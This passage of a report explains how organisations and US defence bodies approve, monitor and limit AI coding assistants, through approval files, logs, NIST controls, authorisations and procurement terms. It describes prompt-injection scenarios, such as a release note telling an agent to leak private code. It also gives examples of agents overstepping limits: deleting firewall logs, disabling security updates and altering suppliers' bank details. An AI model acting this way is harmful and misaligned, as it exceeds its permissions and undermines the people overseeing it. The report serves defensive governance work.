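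Privacy is a more serious concern. Prompts can contain customers' data or personal remarks, and managers could use the recordings to monitor developers. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for a shared scientific computing platform. The platform ties every agent action to a user and records each user's level of use, but it records session content only with consent. This protects ordinary users, but someone who intends to misuse an agent can refuse consent.

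Recordings also spread secrets. Anthropic warns that if Claude Code reads a password file or runs a command that prints a key, the value goes into the transcript as plain text. Copying transcripts to a central log puts many such values in one place. A GitHub feature in public preview scans pipeline logs for secrets, but keeping credentials out of the assistant's environment is more reliable.

Full recording is worth these drawbacks for an unattended assistant such as the updater, because nobody watches it work and its scheduled sessions contain few personal prompts. The organisation could keep the recordings for 90 days in a store that only a few investigators can open, and keep the nine fields for two years because they reveal much less. These periods are a judgement and should be longer if the organisation tends to discover incidents late.

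For developers' own sessions, the organisation could record the nine fields and the commands, and save the full content only when the assistant can reach production systems. It should tell developers in advance what it records and who can read it. It also has to decide what to save before an incident happens, because it cannot recover a session that nobody saved.

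## How a security officer decides whether to approve an assistant

The fictional package updater now has its own account, narrow permissions, review rules, short-lived tokens and a log. Before it starts work, a security officer should collect these details in one file, check that the restrictions work, and record who accepts the remaining risk. The approval should specify the assistant's configuration as well as its name, because the same assistant can run with or without a sandbox, a reviewer or access to secrets.

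Bradshaw's imagined procurement assistant had no such file. It placed orders that breached the rules. It also changed suppliers' bank details during a routine meant to correct data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Nobody had stated how much the assistant could do on its own. The evidence was chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which clearly showed what had happened.

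### The approval file

The updater's file could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry | Test before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Two named members of the platform team | Both confirm that they accept the job |
| Purpose | Propose new versions of third-party packages | The updater handles a sample of past updates correctly |
| Repositories | Three, all private | Its token cannot open a fourth |
| Credentials | One-hour GitHub token, app's private key, package registry key, model vendor's key | The assistant's environment contains no long-lived key |
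| Approval points | One person approves each merge, or two if a person started the task | GitHub refuses a merge without approval |
| Logs | Nine fields for two years, session recordings for 90 days | A harmless action appears with all nine fields |
| Shutdown | Suspend the app, cancel its jobs and pause the schedule | Someone other than the owner does this, and an already issued token stops working |
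| Remaining risk | A reviewer may approve a malicious package version | A named manager accepts this in writing |
| Expiry | Three months after approval | The job that requests tokens refuses to do so after a test date |

The officer should watch the tests succeed, since a file can describe a restriction that someone has switched off. The expiry date also needs to be enforced by software. All the updater's GitHub tokens come from one small job, which can stop requesting them on that date. If nobody renews the approval, package updates stop and the team notices.

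The entry for the remaining risk should describe what could happen and why the controls might miss it, because the next reviewer can't check a label such as "medium". In this case, a reviewer could approve malicious code because the pull request may not show it. The manager responsible for the affected software should decide whether to accept that risk, because the security officer doesn't bear the consequences if the software fails. US government systems have a formal process for this decision.

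The officer might also question the 90-day limit on recordings. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga notes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach and Google took about four months to confirm one involving Gemini. With 90-day retention, investigators would have had six days to save the earliest recordings in the first case and would have been too late in the second. Keeping the updater's recordings for 180 days would take at most 360 GB.

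### Is the task suitable?

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It covers AI agents in general and groups their risks into five categories:

- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has too much access or an attacker steals its identity. In the agencies' example, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent's own identity appears in them.
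- **Design and configuration risks** include checking a permission once at start-up and relying on the answer afterwards, or separating systems so poorly that an intruder can move between them.
- **Behaviour risks** include pursuing a goal in a harmful way. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structural risks** come from connections between agents and tools, which can spread one agent's error to others.
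- **Accountability risks** arise when several agents contribute to a result and nobody can establish which decision caused a mistake.

One of the behaviour examples is close to a coding assistant's work. An organisation lets an agent that installs security patches write across the whole file system. An insider without administrative rights asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Linking the agent's actions to the insider's identity would have blocked the deletion.

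On identity, the agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents and denying access to any agent or key not in it. On privilege, they want systems to check authorisation at every request and agents to present fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. On monitoring, they recommend recording tool calls, privilege changes and internal reasoning as well as inputs and outputs. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

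An organisation that buys an assistant cannot implement all of this. GitHub accepts the updater's token for up to an hour without fresh proof, so the officer should record that gap as a remaining risk. The agencies also advise organisations to use only components that the owner fully understands, which, taken literally, would exclude every large language model.

Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They set no threshold for low risk, but recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those criteria, opening a pull request is low-risk because a reviewer can close it before anything runs in production, but releasing a malicious package isn't low-risk because customers may install it before anyone notices. The updater's work therefore counts as low-risk only while people control merging and its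 jobs have no access to secrets. If one of its three repositories contains payment software, the officer should exclude that repository or record a strong reason for including it.

Following this advice strictly would keep assistants away from much of the code that companies most want help with. The agencies note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Risk also depends on the assistant's access as well as the code's sensitivity. An assistant that drafts changes to sensitive code in a sandbox, with no network access or credentials beyond its connection to the model, may be safer than one with a broad token in an unimportant project. But the agencies' caution is reasonable while prompt injection has no reliable cure, and they present it as a position to hold until security practices and standards mature. An officer can treat the advice as the default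 and require a written reason for each exception.

The agencies also recommend starting with little access and adding more as results justify it. The updater could work in one repository for a month before getting access to the other two. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a similar approach in a Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone trial that turned contracts into network access rules. The companies required a dry run, human approval of high-risk changes and a controlled rollout, and they tested the system with conflicting or incomplete data. A comparable test for the updater would be to plant a harmless instruction in a release note.

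### The NIST control catalogue

An officer can check the file against NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. US federal agencies use this catalogue, which groups its controls into 20 families. NIST wrote most of the controls without a particular technology in mind, so they already apply to assistants. Many controls leave a blank for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review accounts.

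Four parts of the catalogue matter most here:

- **Accounts (AC-2).** The organisation assigns account managers, approves new accounts, monitors and reviews their use, and removes them when they are no longer needed. It can also restrict an account by time of day or place of origin, so the updater's account might work only from the build pipeline.
- **Least privilege (AC-6).** STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an unofficial copy, shows that this control covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as users. That wording fits an assistant, though the difficulty of predicting its needs remains.
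- **Audit (AU-2, AU-3 and AU-6).** These cover which events to log, what each record contains, and how people review the records. An addition to AU-3 limits personal information in logs, which is relevant to recorded prompts.
- **Authenticators (IA-5).** This is NIST's term for passwords, certificates and similar proofs of identity. NIST includes a provision against embedding fixed, unencrypted ones, which would cover the passwords that Claude Code saved in its permission files.

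In AC-2, NIST lists shared and temporary accounts among the types an organisation may wish to prohibit. A ban on shared accounts suits assistants well, but a ban on temporary accounts could rule out giving an assistant a new identity for each task, an option NIST's identity project is considering.

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), with a concept paper in August 2025. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay selects controls for a particular technology, modifies them where necessary, adds guidance and can fill in the blanks. The five proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents. Digital Health Insights reports that the single-agent category includes coding assistants.

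NIST has not yet published a draft of the agent overlay. It originally aimed to publish its first overlay draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, with examples about equipment maintenance and job applications, and moved the target for a full draft to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. On 20 October, the project's page, under its new name *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The agent overlay is last in the planned order, and NIST expects to finalise the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

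In the outline, NIST applies least privilege to AI agents and other non-human identities, and suggests unique, unshared identities for the programs that train, run and monitor a model. It proposes including AU-2 and AU-6 in the overlay, but not AC-2 or IA-5. The list is incomplete, and the overlay is meant for organisations that already apply NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which include AC-2 and IA-5. For now, an officer has to interpret these general controls on accounts and credentials without advice specific to agents.

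### Testing the service account comparison

NIST lists "service" as an account type, and AWS advises customers to run agents under service identities separate from human ones. Both support the proposal to govern assistants as if they were service accounts, but some of the usual controls work better than others.

| Control | For a service account | For an assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List each account | Also record the model, tools and location; one using a developer's login has no account to list | Needs changing |
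| Owner | Name a team responsible for the program | Also identify the person who started each task | Needs changing |
| Scope | Read the program and grant what it uses | Nobody can list every action in advance, though past runs help with narrow jobs | Fails for open-ended work |
| Rotation | Replace the key and revoke the old one | Do the same | Carries over unchanged |
| Access review | Remove rights the program doesn't use | Also check that each use was part of a task, and repeat the review when the model changes | Needs changing |
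| Monitoring | Look for departures from a regular pattern | Compare actions with the task, because normal work varies | Needs changing |
| Removal | Disable the account and delete its keys | Also remove its schedules, saved memory and rules files, and any access it created | Needs changing |

Key rotation also applies to assistants because a receiving system treats a key the same way whoever holds it. Rotation doesn't correct excessive access, and NIST warns that moving to newer protocols doesn't automatically correct it either.

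Scope is the hardest control to transfer, because an assistant's permissions only set an outer limit on what it might do. Under NIST's identity principles, as Biometric Update summarises them, systems should therefore keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try.

One possible solution is to set the limit for each task. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on NIST's August post, describes an approach in which people approve a "flight plan" limiting what an agent may do before it starts. The updater's plan might allow it to read one package's release notes, edit two files, run the tests and open one pull request. This works for a routine update, but for a bug with an unknown cause, the plan would have to be very broad, or the assistant would keep stopping to ask for changes to it.

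When reviewing an assistant's access, a security officer can't assume that it needs every right it has used. A backup program that regularly reads a table probably needs that table, but an assistant may use a right because it followed a hostile instruction or took an unnecessary shortcut. A reviewer who keeps every right that appears in the log could therefore permanently leave the assistant with access it doesn't need.

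A monitoring alarm that reacts to unusual behaviour may go off constantly for an assistant that fixes varied bugs, yet miss a malicious package update that looks routine. The Mitiga executive recommends using the logs of the systems an agent acts on to establish what behaviour is normal, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the advice is sound because the assistant doesn't write those logs.

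### What should reopen the file

The procurement agent in the joint guidance became dangerous partly because nobody checked its permissions after launch. An expiry date forces a periodic review, but some changes should be reviewed sooner.

| Change | Why it matters | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The assistant may act differently with the same permissions | A sample of past updates and the planted instruction |
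| New tool connection | The tool may bring in hostile text or offer a way to send data out | Network limits, credentials and what the tools can do together |
| Wider scope | A new repository may contain secrets or have weaker branch rules | Every forbidden action, in the new repository |
| New people or events that can start it | Strangers may gain influence, as they did at Cline | Who can start a task and whose text the assistant reads |
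| New vendor default | A product may start asking for approval less often, as Claude Code did | The settings in use against those in the file |
| Owner leaves | Nobody may respond to an alarm | The deputy's acceptance, or suspension |
| Incident or failed test | A control did not work as the file describes | The cause, before the assistant restarts |

NIST's outline gives some support for this approach. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and recommends scanning for vulnerabilities after significant changes to a model or pipeline. Both points apply at least as strongly to an assistant that can act on its output.

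A new tool that looks harmless by itself can be risky in combination with an assistant's existing access. Suppose the updater can already read private code and strangers' release notes, and someone connects it to a chat service so that it can announce its updates. An attacker could then write a release note containing instructions to post private code in a channel that outsiders can read. Booth and colleagues ask whether authorisation policies could update automatically when an agent gains new tools. Until systems can do this, a person has to review the combination.

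A customer may not notice when a vendor changes the model. If the vendor reports the full model identifier, the updater's pipeline can compare it before each run with the one in the file, and stop if they differ. Otherwise, the officer can schedule the sample tests to run weekly and record the uncertainty as a remaining risk.

A full review after every small update would soon become a formality. For a minor model update, the owner could run the tests and add the results to the file, and the officer would need to act only if a test failed. The officer should always review new tools, wider scope and new ways to start the assistant, because they change what an attacker could reach or influence.

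### Assistants that nobody approved

The file covers only assistants the officer knows about, not any that a developer runs under a borrowed login without telling anyone. If the developer also uses a personal subscription, the organisation may be unable to see session records or control how the vendor handles its code.

A common argument against banning assistants is that a ban leads developers to hide their use. Developers who find assistants useful may switch to personal accounts and remove the labels that identify AI-assisted commits. A developer whose assistant leaks a key may hesitate to report the leak, because the report would reveal that they broke the ban. The organisation would then face the same risks but know less about them.

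The difficulty of detecting assistants supports this argument. Labels are often missing and detectors are unreliable, so an organisation that relied on commit records to enforce a ban would miss many users and wrongly accuse others.

A ban may still persuade many developers to stop using assistants. Suppose 90 developers would use them if the organisation approved, and that hidden use is three times as risky per person. A ban would reduce the total risk if fewer than 30 continued in secret, and increase it if more did. The factor of three is only an illustration, and an organisation would struggle to measure either the real factor or the number of secret users. The result depends heavily on enforcement. A company that manages its laptops, restricts their network connections and issues tokens only to approved machines can make secret use much harder than one that only publishes a rule.

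A ban therefore makes most sense for repositories where the harm would be severe and the organisation can enforce the ban. Elsewhere, quick approval is likely to work better. The officer could approve one standard configuration in advance, with a sandbox, central settings and no credentials except those for the model, and let developers start using it the same day. According to @IT, NIST expects local use of agents to continue and suggests limiting it with hardened environments and strict sandboxes. Developers would need a full approval file only when they wanted the assistant to push code, use secrets or run unattended.

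The officer should still look for unapproved assistants. The joint guidance recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. For coding assistants, the officer can check places such as the apps and tokens connected to the code platform, the software on managed laptops, network connections to model vendors, and assistants' settings files in repositories. An assistant that uses a borrowed login won't appear in the list of apps, and one on a personal laptop may not appear in any of these places.

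When the search finds an assistant with access to production systems or secrets, the officer should revoke that access before discussing approval. A sandboxed assistant with no such access can move to the standard configuration. The organisation could also give developers 30 days to report their assistants without punishment, provided they also report any credentials the assistants could read.

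## How US defence authorises AI-assisted development

In the fictional organisation, a named manager accepts the risk that remains after the security officer's tests. In the US Department of Defense (DoD), which recent department documents call the Department of War (DoW), a government official accepts or rejects that risk by granting or refusing an authorisation to operate (ATO). No DoD system may begin operating without a valid authorisation. Since 8 September 2026 the department has also had rules specifically for AI-assisted software development, but they don't cover the assistant's own credentials.

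### From a proposed tool to an ATO

*Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), an instruction that binds the whole Department of Defense (DoD), sets out the authorisation process, a seven-step procedure called the Risk Management Framework (RMF). Suppose a contractor's team maintains three open-source mapping libraries for a DoD mission-planning system and wants to use the package updater on them.

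| Step | Who does what | For the package updater |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The authorising official sets the system's boundary, and the system owner lists the information inside it | The boundary includes the updater's container, its repositories and the job that requests its tokens |
| Categorise | The owner rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the official or a representative approves the rating | A malicious package would mainly harm integrity |
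| Select | The owner chooses controls from NIST's catalogue and writes a security plan | The plan includes the one-hour token and the ban on merging |
| Implement | The owner puts the controls in place and records any departures from the plan | The team sets up the branch rules and the sandbox |
| Assess | An assessor tests the controls, and the owner plans repairs for those that fail | The assessor tries each forbidden action with the updater's token |
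| Authorise | The official weighs the remaining risk and decides | The official accepts or rejects the chance that a reviewer misses a malicious package |
| Monitor | The programme tracks changes and tests the system at least once a year | The team reports new model versions and tools |

The official can grant an ATO, grant one with conditions, allow testing for an interim period, or refuse. An interim authorisation might suit a month's trial in one repository. The official can also downgrade or revoke an authorisation at any time.

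Authorising officials must work for the government and know the technology involved. They can delegate the preparatory work but not the decision, so a contractor can build the updater and write most of the paperwork but cannot approve the updater. The Department of Defense prefers officials who lead the mission or business that depends on the system, rather than only people from IT offices. If the risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of the military service or agency reviews the case before the official issues an ATO.

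In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, but a team can expect the same work as under the RMF, perhaps with new names. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches every new phase to existing RMF steps. Design covers the first three, and Build, Test, Onboard and Operations cover one each. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the construct replaces the RMF, but the Department of War's *Library* of policies still listed the RMF instruction in July 2026.

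### When an assistant needs a new decision

DoD puts software components smaller than a system through a process called Assess Only instead of issuing each one an ATO. A team tests the component and adds the results to the authorisation file of the system that will contain it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) divides an AI system into a model and the infrastructure that runs it. The infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate (ATO), while the model needs only an assessment. Adding a model to an authorised system typically requires no new authorisation, but the team must add the model's origin, training background, scan results and test results to the system's file. If the model changes the system's level of risk, the system should get a new authorisation. The authorising official makes the final decision.

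A coding assistant also brings tools and credentials, which can change the risk more than the model does. Applied to assistants, the guide's test would give roughly these results:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| New model version with the same access | Assess Only, unless tests show new behaviour that raises the risk |
| New assistant that drafts code in a sandbox, with no credentials for other systems | Assess Only |
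| Assistant gains the right to push branches and open pull requests | The official decides, based on who can merge and what the pipeline runs |
| Assistant gains deployment credentials | New authorisation, because a misled assistant could now change a live system |
| Vendor-hosted assistant connects from outside the boundary | Authorisation for the vendor's service, and an agreement covering the connection |

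The agreement in the last row matters because an assistant inside the boundary may hold a token for a system outside it. The Department of Defense requires such agreements to describe the interaction and the authority for it, partly so that network defenders don't mistake the AI system's activity for an attack. The agreement for the updater should therefore identify the updater's account and list the actions that account may take.

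According to Code.mil's AI4SDLC guide, AI-generated code, automated pipeline steps and the files that define an agent's behaviour must fit within the boundary of the authorisation to operate (ATO), or the team must formally update the ATO. Including the behaviour files is sensible because editing one can change what an assistant does without changing its model or permissions.

The RMF instruction also requires teams to update their RMF work after any "significant" modification. The detailed definition of "significant" is on a DoD website that requires a DoD certificate, or an outside certificate with a DoD sponsor. A vendor with neither has to ask the programme for the definition.

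Continuous authorisation could reduce the number of separate decisions. Under this arrangement, a system keeps its ATO by showing that it meets DoD's standards for monitoring and active cyber defence. In July 2025 the department was still working out the criteria for AI systems.

### What DoW Instruction 8430.01 requires

The newest rules are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), also called DoW Instruction 8430.01. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August. The instruction covers software throughout its life, but research and prototypes funded under certain early budget categories are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use.

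Developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code they generate or modify with AI. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety. The Department of War classes all AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, as "unverified input", so it needs the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Reviewers must look for subtle bugs, vulnerabilities, copyright problems and licence obligations before the code joins the main codebase.

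The instruction doesn't define "security-critical" or require a person to review other changes, so a programme could let an automated reviewer handle those. For the updater, a new version of an encryption library clearly needs review by a person. A new version of a date-formatting package might not, although a malicious one could do just as much harm because it runs with the application's rights. The fictional organisation requires a person to approve every merge, which goes beyond the minimum and is safer.

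Developers may not enter non-public code, configuration scripts, infrastructure definitions or documentation into a generative AI service unless the service resides on DoD information systems and is approved for DoD use. A developer's personal subscription meets neither condition. It is less clear whether a vendor's government cloud meets both, so the programme should get written confirmation that it does.

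For its own proprietary software, DoD may use only AI services that have passed its formal cybersecurity approval. The vendor must guarantee by contract that nobody will use government data or prompts to train public or outside models. The service must also let designated authorities audit and monitor its use. The AI provisions don't specify what the audit log must contain or how long it must be kept, though separate rules on government records apply.

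These services must also meet the requirements in the tailoring guide. However, the guide calls its contents guidance and best practices, and lets each programme choose the controls that are appropriate and feasible. So two programmes could apply quite different standards to the same assistant and both comply.

The September instruction requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and to include this record in the software's evidence package. Of the nine fields that link an assistant's records, this covers only the model version. In its May guide, Code.mil expected a planned instruction to require an "AI bill of materials" that also covers definitions of an agent's behaviour. The required record leaves out those definitions, so an auditor might learn which model wrote a change but not which rules file was guiding the model.

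The heads of DoD's services and agencies must treat build pipelines as critical infrastructure and authorise, monitor and protect them according to their effect on the mission. Adversarial security tests must include pipelines and source code repositories as well as running applications. These rules cover the places where outsiders took control of assistants in the April and August disclosures.

US Cyber Command, which directs the department's cyber defence, specifies the logs and other security data that cloud services, platforms and pipelines must provide. It could use this power to require the nine fields from an assistant that runs in a pipeline. The provision doesn't mention developers' laptops, where an assistant's session records are easiest to delete.

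### The missing rules on identity and credentials

The instruction contains no rule on whether an assistant needs its own account, how broad its tokens may be, how long they may last, or when a team must rotate them. The word "credentials" appears only in connection with training qualifications. Four provisions come closest:

| Provision | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8.b | Authorising, monitoring and protecting pipelines | Which secrets a job with an assistant may hold |
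| 3.5.f | Least privilege, authentication and authorisation in the software that DoD builds or buys | The access of the assistant that writes the software |
| 3.6.b(2) | Access controls when an AI service processes information about individuals | Access to repositories and deployment systems |
| 3.6.d(2) | Auditing and monitoring of an approved AI service | Whether the log can separate the assistant from the developer |

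Under this instruction alone, one programme could run its updater with a developer's 90-day token for 40 repositories, while another could use a one-hour token for a single repository.

Authorising officials in the Department of Defense can apply the general NIST controls on accounts, least privilege and authenticators to an AI coding assistant through the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The department also has instructions on authentication and access management, which may cover an assistant's account. In its tailoring guide, the department advises organisations to limit access to authorised users, devices and service accounts, and to restrict what each may do.

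These general controls leave each official to make the hardest choices, such as whether an assistant may use a developer's login or whether its token must identify the person who started the task. An official who approves an assistant under the new instruction should write its identity, scope and token lifetime into the ATO's conditions. Otherwise a team could later widen the token's scope without breaching the ATO or the instruction.

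### AI4SDLC's advice on access and approvers

Code.mil's guide advises teams to set an agent's access boundaries as they would for a service account, with least privilege, an explicit scope, regular reviews and audits. It also recommends controlling access to the keys for AI services and setting spending limits for each user, team and workflow.

The Department of War presents its *#AI4SDLC* site as a playbook of practical guidance. Its advice isn't binding, except where it repeats an existing rule, such as the requirement to authorise AI tools under the Risk Management Framework (RMF).

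When government staff and contractors share a project, Code.mil recommends that each programme specify which approvals of an assistant's work must come from government personnel at each level of autonomy. The right to approve should follow the programme's government oversight structure, not automatically go to the nearest qualified engineer. On the mapping libraries, for example, a contractor's engineer might approve routine updates while a government technical lead approves changes to security libraries.

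For contractor teams, Code.mil traces accountability through contracting officers, programme managers and government technical leads rather than the individual developer. The September instruction holds developers and their teams fully accountable, and adds that using AI doesn't relieve the government of responsibility. Both positions can hold if the developer is responsible for the quality of a change and the government approver is responsible for accepting it. A programme should write this division down before an incident, while both sides still have a reason to agree.

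### Speed against caution

The Department of War calls AI-assisted development "a significant force multiplier" and wants teams to use it confidently in mission-critical work. The May 2026 joint guidance from US and allied agencies instead advises organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The strongest argument for speed is that delay is also a security risk. If a planning system has a known vulnerability, an assistant that prepares the repair in an hour may protect it better than a team that takes a month. Limiting assistants to unimportant projects would keep them out of the software where quick repairs matter most. The instruction also combines faster delivery with automated tests, build records and continuous monitoring, so a team doesn't have to give up checks to move faster. Slow approval may also lead developers to use assistants secretly, as a ban can.

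The argument for caution is that prompt injection has no reliable cure, some military failures cannot be reversed, and more code helps only if people can review it. Code.mil, the department's own site, puts mission assurance ahead of speed. It cites an analysis of more than 200 million lines of code by GitClear, a company that measures software development. The analysis found more duplicated and rewritten code in AI-assisted repositories where human review was less intensive. This is a correlation, and teams that review less may differ in other ways, but the instruction gives no figures for its claim about speed and quality.

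Under the instruction, components "should" use AI to modernise software and "can" use it to automate development, while most of the safeguards are mandatory. An authorising official can therefore begin with low-risk tasks and still comply. Elsewhere in the document, however, the department puts pressure on its components by telling them to adapt older approval processes for continuous delivery and delegate decisions to the lowest practical level.

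The argument for speed is stronger for assistants that only draft code in an approved environment. It is better to start cautiously with assistants that can push code or use secrets, because the instruction has no specific rules for their credentials.

### One assistant from IL2 to IL5

The Department of Defense (DoD) uses impact levels (ILs) to rate the sensitivity of the data a cloud service may hold. IL2 covers public information, and IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. IL5 covers unclassified information that needs more protection, including data from national security systems.

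The contractor's three mapping libraries are public, so the updater can work on them in an IL2 development system, even though the mission-planning system that uses them runs at IL5. The instruction classes software with a specific military application as controlled technical information, a type of controlled unclassified information. By the guide's definitions, the mission-planning system's own code therefore doesn't belong at IL2, even during development. A team could misread the instruction's IL2 minimum for cloud-hosted software factories as permission to develop any unclassified code at IL2.

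Code.mil warns that a team developing at IL2 for an IL5 deployment faces IL5 constraints on what it produces, wherever it produces it. Some obligations therefore change even if the updater never leaves IL2:

| Obligation | At IL2 | When the libraries go to IL5 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The development system's official covers the updater | The planning system's official decides whether to accept the libraries, and can reuse the IL2 evidence | Rule |
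| Human review | A person approves security- and safety-critical changes | The same, but a harmless function in a library may be critical in the planning system | Rule |
| Model record | The team records the models and versions it used | The record goes with the release | Rule |
| Chain of custody | Starts when the assistant generates a change | Continues through deployment | Guidance |
| Data handling | The updater reads public code | Error reports and test data from IL5 must not go back to the updater | Rule for non-public data |

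Developers could easily overlook the last row when a new version of a library fails in the planning system. They may want to paste the error message into the updater's task at IL2, but the message could contain server names or mission data, which the IL2 assistant is not allowed to receive.

Credentials should not cross between the levels either. The updater doesn't need a token for anything at IL5, because the planning system's pipeline can fetch each release, check its signature and build record, and run its own tests. An attacker who takes over the updater could then propose a malicious change but could not use the updater's token to reach the planning system.

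If the team later wanted an assistant for the mission-planning code itself, it would need a separate installation at the right impact level, with its own account and credentials and a model approved for that data. The planning system's authorising official would also have to decide whether the change in risk requires a new authorisation. Above IL2, Code.mil advises starting at autonomy Levels 0 and 1, so people would apply the assistant's changes by hand until the team had tested its safeguards with that data.

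## What defence procurement offices should require

An authorising official can stop the package updater from running, but cannot make a vendor hand over its logs or give notice of a new model. The government usually has to get these commitments in the contract, and it has the most bargaining power before award, while companies are still competing.

DoD can pay for AI-assisted development by buying an assistant for its own developers or by buying software from a contractor whose developers use one.

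| | DoD buys the assistant | A contractor uses the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Repository credentials | DoD issues and revokes them | The contractor issues and revokes them |
| Model vendor's key | DoD holds it, or the vendor does if it hosts the assistant | The contractor or its vendor holds it |
| Logs | DoD's code platform, its developers' machines and the vendor's servers | The contractor's platform and machines, and the vendor's servers |
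| What DoD can inspect without a special term | Its own accounts, settings and platform logs | The delivered software and the records that come with it |
| What DoD needs a contract term to see | The vendor's logs and its staff's access to them | Token permissions, commands, approvals and failed attempts |

If a contractor's staff use an assistant that DoD supplies on a government platform, DoD holds the credentials, as in the first column.

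A buyer of finished software learns little about the assistant from the delivery. The delivery may include a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in the software. An SBOM can show that a release contains a certain version of a package, but not that an assistant chose that version or that the assistant's token also gave access to 37 unrelated repositories.

### The February 2026 call for coding tools

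On 19 February 2026 DoD invited companies to offer coding assistants for its own developers. Army Contracting Command's office at Aberdeen Proving Ground published the call, *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026), for DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Officials wrote that DoD's developers lacked standard access to tools common in the private sector.

MeriTalk reports that the call covered two kinds of tool. The first works inside a code editor, where it completes code, answers questions and reviews changes. The second is an agent that runs from the command line and carries out multi-step tasks, including testing and deployment, with human oversight. The second kind is much riskier because an agent that helps deploy software may need credentials for live systems.

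The security terms mainly concerned hosting. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users*, the tool or its infrastructure had to hold, or be able to obtain, both FedRAMP High authorisation and a provisional authorisation at IL5 from the Defense Information Systems Agency. FedRAMP High is the strictest standard level in the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. DoD also wanted versions it could run in its own cloud accounts, on its own premises and on networks with no outside connection. The tools had to mark which code came from AI. Army Contracting Command expected tens of thousands to 100,000 users.

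Neither MeriTalk nor DefenseScoop mentions any terms covering the assistant's own account, its repository rights or the lifetime of its tokens. An IL5 approval doesn't resolve these points, because an assistant in an approved cloud could still use a developer's login and change every repository that developer can write to. Marking code as AI-generated doesn't record which credential the assistant used.

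Companies had until 6 March to submit a short brief. The office could then invite them to pitch, perhaps with a demonstration, and later to submit a full proposal. On 20 April it cancelled the entire call without making any awards. The office gave no reason in its notice and named no replacement, though it encouraged companies to watch for future opportunities.

MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that DoD added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both with IL5 accreditation, to its internal AI platform on 31 August. The platform, GenAI.mil, already offered Google's Gemini and has had more than 1.7 million users. DoD describes the new general assistants as help with work such as planning, logistics and market research, so they don't replace the command-line agents in the cancelled call.

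*AI-Powered Software Development and Modernization* (2025), a Department of the Air Force request to industry, asked about both AI-assisted and fully autonomous coding. It asked companies to list the AI development tools they had used on defence networks, and to state whether each had an authorisation to operate (ATO) and at what impact level. It also asked where data would reside and how the company would encrypt it. Procurement offices can reuse these questions and check many of the answers against documents. They should also ask about credentials, such as whether the assistant can work without a developer's login and how quickly an administrator can revoke its tokens.

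### What a contractor already owes

When a contractor's developers use the assistant, DoD relies mainly on its general rules for contractors' systems. These are in the DFARS, DoD's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing. DFARS clause 252.204-7012 covers contractors whose systems handle controlled defence information. They must protect those systems under NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for organisations outside government. They must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. An outside cloud service that holds the information must meet security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level.

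DoD rearranged many of its purchasing clauses in 2026, but these duties remain. Peerless, a compliance vendor, lists 252.204-7012 among the clauses that did not change. Summit 7, another vendor, says contractors still follow Revision 2 of SP 800-171 because DoD told contracting officers to use it, even though the clause refers to the most current version.

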